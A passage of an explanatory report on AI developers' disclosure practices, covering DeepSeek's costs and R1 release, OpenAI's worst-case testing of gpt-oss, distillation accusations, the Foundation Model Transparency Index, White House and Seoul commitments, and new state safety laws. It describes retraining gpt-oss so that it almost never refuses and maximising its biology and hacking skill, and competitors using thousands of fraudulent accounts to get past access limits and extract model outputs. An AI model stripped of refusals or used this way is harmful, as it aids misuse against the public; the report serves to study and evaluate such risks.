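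DeepSeek had published the model's size and the amount of training data, so outsiders could check whether the reported chip hours were plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to those numbers and predicted about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It put the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. Since the two hour counts are close, DeepSeek probably didn't grossly understate its final run, but the comparison doesn't show how many failed runs came before.

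Some readers read more into DeepSeek's numbers than the company had claimed. When DeepSeek reported R1's additional cost of $294,000, Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025) compared that sum with much higher figures for American rivals. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that the $294,000 was on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the underlying model.

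### How investors, rivals and governments reacted

heise online's *Deepseek-R1* recalls crisis meetings at competitors and a crash in the share price of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. Nvidia lost about 17% of its value on 27 January 2025, as investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. V3's cost had been public for a month by then, so they were probably reacting more to R1's performance and sudden popularity than to the figure itself. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry.

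In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order limiting the use of DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). The order can't recall copies of the models that people have already downloaded.

DeepSeek's release of R1's weights was a strong signal of capability, because a company without a good model can't release one, and anyone could test R1 without trusting DeepSeek's scores. It was a much weaker signal of care. A careful developer has to test for dangers before an irreversible release and may have to cancel it. A careless developer can skip the tests, so releasing weights is easier for it, which is the reverse of what Spence's theory requires. DeepSeek did show that it was willing to share its methods, but a company can do that and still be careless about misuse.

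### What the Nature paper added

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper and, according to CGTN (2025), called R1 the first major language model to go through formal peer review. Reviewer Lewis Tunstall welcomed the precedent because it is hard to judge whether a model poses risks without such sharing. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, said DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" (Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*). A company with shoddy or invented results would have had more to fear from review, so submitting the paper was reasonable evidence of scientific honesty.

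The revised paper includes a long safety report. DeepSeek's own chatbot checks conversations with a filter that looks for suspicious keywords and then sends the exchange to V3 for review. On 1,120 questions that DeepSeek wrote, R1 gave unsafe answers 8.5% of the time with this filter and 25.2% without it. The unsafe rate was 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. People who download R1 don't get the filter, so 25.2% is the relevant rate for them unless they build their own filter, as DeepSeek recommends.

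Guo and colleagues also warned that further training could remove R1's protections. But they took some of their comparison scores from a public website in April 2025, three months after R1's release, so at least part of this assessment came too late to influence the release. The tests measured how often R1 gave harmful answers, but not how much those answers would help someone do serious harm.

### Testing gpt-oss at its worst

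In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, after running dangerous-capability evaluations. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Because an attacker can retrain an open model, the OpenAI researchers retrained gpt-oss themselves and measured its dangerous capabilities.

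OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and more than a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models until it almost never refused requests, without reducing its abilities. Then they made one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, using the same training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

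The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. The comparison with o3 shows how dangerous gpt-oss could become. The researchers also compared the biology version with three open models: DeepSeek's updated R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. This second comparison shows how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download.

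| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Usually the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | About equal | About 3 to 5 points above R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking contests | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

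OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them. The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models for harm. The absolute results could be too low, because the team had limited training data and simple software tools, and a determined attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI had reduced the amount of biology text in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar one without that reduction.

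The researchers acknowledged that judging each release only by what it adds can miss a large cumulative increase. If each new open model scores 4 points above the last, five releases raise the score by 20 points, even though each increase looks small. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit that no open model may exceed.

### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods rather than repeat the tests, because the training was expensive. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting 9. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise.

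The review changed some results. METR asked for further checks on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. This was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten human experts, so it was especially important in deciding whether a model would count as High. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model.

METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study. METR said this did not affect its conclusions.

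Publishing such a test is a better signal of care than publishing refusal rates. The test takes staff time and a lot of computing, and a company with a dangerous model may have to cancel the release because of the result. But a careless company could attack its own model half-heartedly and report that it found little. Outside review makes that harder. So does the release, because anyone with enough money can then repeat the attack and embarrass the company if it succeeds, though by then nobody can withdraw the model.

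The secret thresholds weaken the signal more. OpenAI published a reassuring result and released the model, but outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release. As in Dye's model, a company could also run the test privately and stay silent if the result were bad. Announcing the test and the threshold beforehand would address both problems.

### Distillation and hidden reasoning

A company that keeps its weights secret can still lose some of their value through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about competitors who distill a company's models without its permission.

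A model's written reasoning is especially useful to competitors training their own models. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number of at most three digits, while the mathematics examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens, nearly all of them worked steps. A competitor that has the full reasoning can train its model to imitate each step, rather than having to work out the steps from the answer alone.

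When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the raw version. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Hiding the reasoning protected OpenAI's investment, but it also prevented users and independent researchers from seeing how o1 had reached an answer or monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour themselves.

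DeepSeek, by contrast, showed R1's full reasoning. It also used about 800,000 training examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, to improve six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, and released those models. OpenAI also gave up the protection of hidden reasoning with gpt-oss, since anyone who runs the model can read everything it writes. The model was weaker than o3 on most of the tests of dangerous capabilities, so OpenAI probably had less to lose by exposing its reasoning.

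Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues later replied that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek had not deliberately added such text in the final phase of V3's main training. The denial is narrow, and outsiders can't check it without the training data.

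According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of these, or 1%, to DeepSeek. That number could still be useful, since R1's fine-tuning used only about 800,000 examples.

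Just Security concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone. Distillation may well have helped Chinese developers, but Anthropic's totals don't show how DeepSeek made R1 a year earlier. The computing reported for V3 is also about what a model of its size should need. The accusers had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic's admission that thousands of fake accounts got past its defences was mildly embarrassing, but the company stood to gain if the government acted against its competitors. Fortune (2026) describes the accusation as part of a wider dispute about where standard industry practice begins.

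### Open models in 2026

Chinese companies now release very large open models. In November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model by parameter count, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The article's Chinese version explains that companies can still earn money from such models by running them for customers and adapting them to particular tasks.

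Releasing weights can also cost a company less than it seems. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because it had run out of computing capacity. It still planned to release the weights that month so that other companies could run the model. Moonshot would lose few sales to those companies while it was turning customers away.

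These developers disclose the most about their engineering, which advertises their skill. Moonshot has described the mechanism that lets K3 process long texts more efficiently, and the delivery company Meituan has reported training a trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips. As with Llama 2, though, developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data, and DeepSeek scored below average on Stanford's 2025 transparency index.

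Poor documentation also makes it hard to tell which models are based on others. Singapore's national AI programme has disclosed that it built its Sea-Lion v4 model on Alibaba's Qwen, but a developer could fine-tune an open model or train on its outputs without mentioning it. Brand and Lambert say it is unclear whether the American order on DeepSeek covers models made in these ways. If it does, agencies will have to rely largely on developers to disclose where their models came from.

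## Scoring the companies: the transparency index and the White House commitments

Two research projects have tried to measure how open the AI industry is as a whole, which a single company's case can't show. A Stanford-led team has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since October 2023. It scores developers on how much they reveal about their main foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many uses. In a separate study, two members of that team and two other researchers examined whether companies had kept promises they made to the White House in 2023.

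### How the index awards points

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. A company gets a point for each indicator its public disclosures satisfy. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses it and what the company forbids.

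A company meets one indicator by disclosing how much data it used to build its model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, met it in 2024 by disclosing that it used 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 it disclosed no figure for its newer model, so it got no point.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers scored each indicator separately and then settled any disagreements. They agreed on 89% of 1,300 initial scores. The team then sent each company its results and invited corrections. The replies raised scores by almost 10 points on average, so a company that responds can score noticeably higher than one that doesn't.

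### Why the average fell

The ten developers in the 2023 edition averaged 37 points, and Meta came first with 54. For the 2024 edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit their own reports, in which they could publish new information. Fourteen developers took part, and the average rose to 58. In 2025 the average fell to just under 41 across 13 companies.

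Scores varied widely around that average. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

Only 5 or 6 points of the 17-point fall in the average came from lower scores for the same companies. The rest came from changes in which companies the team scored. The nine companies in both editions fell from an average of about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. The five that were not in the 2025 edition had averaged roughly 63 in 2024. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5, which brought the overall 2025 average down from 49 to 41.

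Tougher indicators explain some of those 5 or 6 points. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. A company could previously get a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even ones as broad as "text generation", but under the new rules it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. IBM and Writer still raised their scores, so companies could do well under the new rules if they chose to.

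The team has scored six companies in every edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −29 |
| Average | 35.8 | 43.0 | About −10 |

All six scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but their average was still higher than in 2023. AI21 Labs and Amazon account for all of that increase. The other four averaged 44.5 in 2023 and 38.3 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI, which had the highest scores of the six in 2023, had the lowest in 2025.

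Some companies did disclose less, regardless of the scoring rules. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published long ones for earlier models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how the company detects, warns and bans people who misuse its models, but the card for o3 says very little about this. Mistral released open weights for its main 2024 model but not for its main 2025 model.

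Mistral's score was probably also lower because it did not submit a report. The nine companies scored in both editions all wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the Stanford team wrote Mistral's and Anthropic's from public sources. The team's reports scored about half as much as the companies' own, partly because the team had no access to unpublished information. Meta wrote its own report, so this cannot explain the fall in its score.

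Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies approached submitted a report in 2024, but 30% did in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they received no score. One company that declined told the team that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses, though the three highest scorers all do. If the companies that stayed out are more secretive than those that took part, the true industry average is lower than 41.

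The 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. Wan and colleagues expected the next one to show more disclosure about training data, because the European Union now requires summaries of it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is narrower. It covers how 13 organisations document their models' effects on society, and describes progress as uneven. It also warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

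### Where companies disclose least

The 2025 scores vary greatly by subject.

| Subject | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Size and contents of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power and environmental effects | 26% |
| Which customers and products use the model | 29% |
| How the company acquired its training data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
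| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release and updates | 69% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Safeguards for businesses that build on the model | 75% |

Companies mostly disclose what helps them or does them little harm. All 13 published their terms of use, which can protect them in court, and a log of changes to the model, which helps customers. Twelve published tests of the model's capabilities, but only four published tests of its risks when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it reported, a disclosure that could have made good scores look less impressive.

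Companies disclose least about the subjects where disclosure is likely to hurt them, as the writers' lawsuit against Meta showed for training data. Google told the index team that figures for computing power could "give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" and might also help attackers. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic briefly explained that the information was proprietary. A company with something embarrassing to hide could give these same reasons, or the ones OpenAI gave for withholding details of GPT-4.

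IBM got all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney got none. IBM and Writer were the only companies to say what a model cost, and IBM put its Granite 3 8B at about $10 million. The cost of disclosure alone can't explain the gap in scores, because the benefits differ too. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its legal risk, so it has reason to ask where the data came from. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, and the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30.

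IBM may also have less to lose from disclosure, because a rival learns less of value from the recipe for a $10 million model than from that for a leading one. In line with this, Wan and colleagues found that the models thought to have used the most computing came from the companies that revealed the least about that computing.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, these companies are close to pooling, and an outsider can't infer much from a difference of a few points about how careful each one is.

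### Whether the index rewards paperwork

Soon after the first edition, EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, argued in a long critique that a company could raise its score by hiring people to write documents that address each indicator, without changing anything it does. In 2023, each of 82 indicators was satisfied by at least one company, so a company could in principle reach 82 points by copying what others had published. Unlike most small research groups, large companies can afford the staff for this.

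EleutherAI also objected to how the index weighted different kinds of disclosure. Access to a model's weights and training data lets researchers check a developer's claims, but by EleutherAI's count, providing that access earned only 3 of the 100 points. GPT-4 scored 48 even though OpenAI had kept nearly everything about its training secret. Some of the critics had a stake in the scores because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model they thought the index had marked unfairly. But they cited specific errors in the index, such as a point withheld for information that was in BLOOM-Z's own paper.

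The index's creators had already conceded in their 2023 paper that companies can treat transparency as a game and that transparency is not the same as responsibility. In correspondence that EleutherAI quoted, they replied that open weights helped a developer on six indicators, not one. EleutherAI answered that OpenAI had earned five of those six points for GPT-4 without releasing the model's weights.

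The team responded more fully with changes in the 2025 edition. It now accepts a company's tests as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts, and only IBM did this for its risk tests. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the critique, was one of the outside reviewers of the new indicators.

These changes make it harder to score points with vague documents, but the index still measures disclosure rather than safety. Each indicator counts equally, so a company earns as many points for publishing its organisation chart as for publishing its risk tests. IBM satisfied the indicator on risk tests by reporting seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87, for categories such as violence and deception. A long system card with detailed tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons would also earn one point. Stanford has partnerships with IBM and Google, although the team says these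 did not affect the results.

### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues. The administration's later executive order on AI was rescinded, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

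*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text of the commitments, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. To pass on the promise to empower "trust and safety teams", for instance, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act, and only Google and Inflection did.

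| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people identify AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models for dangers, with help from outside experts | 35% |
| Apply AI to major social problems and educate the public | 35% |
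| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% |

The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Several companies that had been signatories for over a year, including Adobe and Stability AI, scored 37%.

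The best result in the table is high partly because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and so passed those indicators automatically. The other half still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

The two figures for protecting weights differ because the study is inconsistent about Palantir, a software company. Its introduction lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points, but its detailed table gives Palantir full marks. By either figure, most of the companies had published no evidence of how they protected their models from theft.

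This doesn't prove that their security was poor. Only the commitment to report capabilities and limitations required companies to publish anything, and a company may sensibly keep its defences to itself. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had met each security indicator, so some disclosure was evidently possible. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index described how they protected their weights, partly because the index had led some of them to publish more. Some companies therefore disclosed information when researchers who were about to publish a ranking asked a specific question, though they hadn't done so after making a general promise to the White House.

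Wang and colleagues' results also fit the pattern of companies making the easiest disclosures first. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for every kind of risk named in the commitments, or of arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

OpenAI kept its promises best by this measure, but scored only 35 out of 100 on the transparency index. IBM scored 95 on the index, but got 53% from Wang and colleagues and no points for testing its models for dangers. IBM may have improved during 2025, and the two projects used different questions. Even so, how well a transparency score works as evidence of care depends on which questions produced it.

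### Whether a broken promise costs anything

A promise constrains a company only if outsiders can tell when the company breaks it and will then penalise the company. The White House commitments were weak on both counts. The text did not define what would count as keeping them, and Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A company accused of breaking a commitment this vague can usually point to something it did that fits the wording.

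The government also didn't set up any way to monitor or penalise the companies. The administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". Journalists did some of the checking instead. A year after the first companies signed, *MIT Technology Review* asked all seven what they had done, and six replied. Companies also published their own accounts of their progress, some of which were generous. Salesforce, for example, credited itself with rewarding people who report security flaws, but didn't say whether the rewards covered its AI systems.

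On this evidence, the commitments were closer to cheap talk than to tied hands. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues report a case in which a company suffered for breaking a commitment, and the institutions that would normally impose a penalty had no role. But neither group studied whether low scorers lost customers, investors or government contracts, so a company may have suffered in ways they didn't look for.

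Signing alone therefore revealed little about a company's conduct, since companies that scored 83% and 13% had signed much the same text. The date of signing was slightly more informative, as the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the group's higher scores may reflect what its members would have done without signing.

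Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they have been met, fit each signatory's business, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months. They praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Such a page lets outsiders look for gaps, though Anthropic still decides what to put on it. Regular reports with known due dates would also make a company's silence easier to interpret. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model without a promised safety report, even though they can rarely see whether it guards its weights properly.

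## Models released without safety reports in 2025, and the rules that followed

In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model without the safety report that outsiders had come to expect. All three had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists the 16 original signatories. The signatories promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model, to be publicly transparent about how they did so, and to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part. They could withhold details that would increase risk, and sensitive commercial information if revealing it would do harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. The commitments covered only frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Companies had until the next summit,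 in France, to publish a safety framework, but the commitments set no deadline for reports on individual models.

| Model | Released | First safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | n/a |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card dated 20 August 2025 | 42 days, by the card's date |

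### Google's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, while advertising that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that a spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said the report was missing because this was an "experimental" release, meant to collect feedback before the finished product. But TIME pointed out that Google had offered the model to its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier, saying it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

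The model card that followed was eight pages long and covered safety only briefly. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking but was not yet dangerous. A longer technical report came out in late June.

Google took even longer to say who else had tested the model. In April it did not answer when Fortune asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had been involved. In August it told TIME that it had shared the model with outside experts, including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and, only after the release, with the institute.

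The late report did not clearly break the Seoul commitments, because Google said it had tested the model beforehand and the commitments set no deadline for reporting the results. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by a group that campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI, accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the promise to assess risks. PauseAI's case is stronger on the promise to explain the role of governments, since Google would not do so even when reporters asked. Google had also promised the White House a report on every major release more powerful than existing models, but that commitment set no deadline either.

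On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians complained to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. Their complaint, published as PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the governments and outside testers involved in each release. In Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025), Google said it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that other companies had apparently broken their promises too, and that the group chose Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

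### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI told reporters that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The company argued that its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. That argument fits the definition of a frontier model in the Seoul commitments, so OpenAI had a stronger case than Google that it had kept its word.

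The decision was still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier statements. Before a 2023 summit in Britain, the company had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. GPT-4.1 also beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming and was faster and more efficient. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that these improvements made a report more important. A criminal could find a model useful even if it isn't the company's best, especially if it is cheap to run.

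xAI gave no explanation at all. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that the company did not respond to questions about whether a system card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered whether xAI had run the tests properly. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, yet TIME wrote nine days later that xAI had not published any safety report. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it later than its date suggests.

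### Why silence was not treated as bad news

According to the unravelling argument, receivers should assume the worst about a company that withholds results it is known to have. Google and Hendrycks had both said that the tests had been run, so neither Google nor xAI could pass for a company that had run none, as withholding companies can in Dye's model. But few people seem to have concluded that the models were dangerous. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called Gemini 2.5 Pro's release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory, but also reported that the model was, by many accounts, now the best in the world.

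Perhaps customers didn't care much about safety reports. If customers in Verrecchia's model give safety only a weight *w*, and disclosure costs *c*, the threshold *T* below which companies stay silent satisfies

wT − c = wT/2, so T = 2c/w.

With a cost of 10 and a weight of 1, only companies with a safety score below 20 out of 100 stay silent. If the weight falls to a quarter, every company below 80 stays silent. Silent companies then score 40 on average, not far below the average of 50 for all companies, so a customer has little reason to be alarmed by a company's silence.

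Customers' comments at the time are consistent with their giving little weight to safety reports. The software developer Manton Reece (2025), an OpenAI customer, found the missing GPT-4.1 card "a little concerning" but didn't want to overreact. Willison mentioned Grok 4's missing card at the end of a complaint about an earlier version of Grok, which had praised Hitler days before Grok 4 came out. He warned that xAI would have to do much better if it expected developers to build on its models, but he objected mainly to the offensive answers, which anyone could see without a safety report.

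Labels also made it unclear when a report was due. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" in March and a "preview" in April, though PauseAI says the two versions were essentially the same. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said a detailed technical report would come only after the 2.5 series became "generally available", so at each stage Google could say the full report was not yet late. OpenAI went further by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, which meant that no report was due at all. But xAI presented Grok 4 as a finished flagship product, so labels can't explain the mild reaction to its release without a safety report.

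Another difficulty is that customers can't tell a late report from one withheld because of bad results. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025. Suppose that, of 20 new models, two have no report because their developers want to hide alarming test results, and six have none because their developers are slow. On launch day, eight models have no report, and only two of those have alarming results. A month later, the slow developers have published, and only the two models with alarming results still have no report. A missing report is therefore much stronger evidence of bad results after a month than on launch day, but by then many customers have already chosen a model. Google's eventual results were fairly reassuring, so anyone who had assumed the worst in March would have been wrong.

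The lack of a penalty probably mattered most, because a penalty could have made Google and xAI publish even if their customers were indifferent. No government enforced the Seoul commitments. Peter Kyle, who became Britain's technology minister, had said in 2024 that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration. Researchers, journalists and parliamentarians did take silence as a bad sign, though more about the companies than about their models, but they could only criticise. Their criticism may have had some effect. Google published its model card a week after Nolan and Kahn's article, although it had already said one was coming.

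### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made much of this voluntary reporting mandatory. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework. By the day they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

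Some information goes only to officials. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

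SB 53 would have weakened Google's excuse for its delay. The law does not count a model as deployed if the company shares it mainly for development or evaluation, but Google would have struggled to apply that exception to a model shared with hundreds of millions of users. The law would also have changed the argument about GPT-4.1, because it defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, not by whether it beats the company's other models. OpenAI has not published that figure for GPT-4.1, so outsiders could not have checked whether a report was due. The law does not require a report for a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even if the model is very capable.

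New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and resemble California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. New York also permits redactions to protect, for example, trade secrets and public safety. Illinois will also require published frameworks and reports to the state, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois is the first state to require such audits.

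Under the European Union's system, officials get more information and the public gets less. The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a detailed report on each such model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The office can allow another 15 working days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report. Google's delay in 2025 was about that long, but under the code officials would have the interim report in the meantime. Companies must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

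The code requires companies to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Companies must give the AI Office the documents without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The AI Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they have to show in some other way that they comply.

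The American federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, such as those companies made to President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know all the standards. Still, outsiders will find it easier to check whether a company hired an auditor by the deadline than whether it kept the vaguer promises of 2023.

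### How quickly companies documented later models

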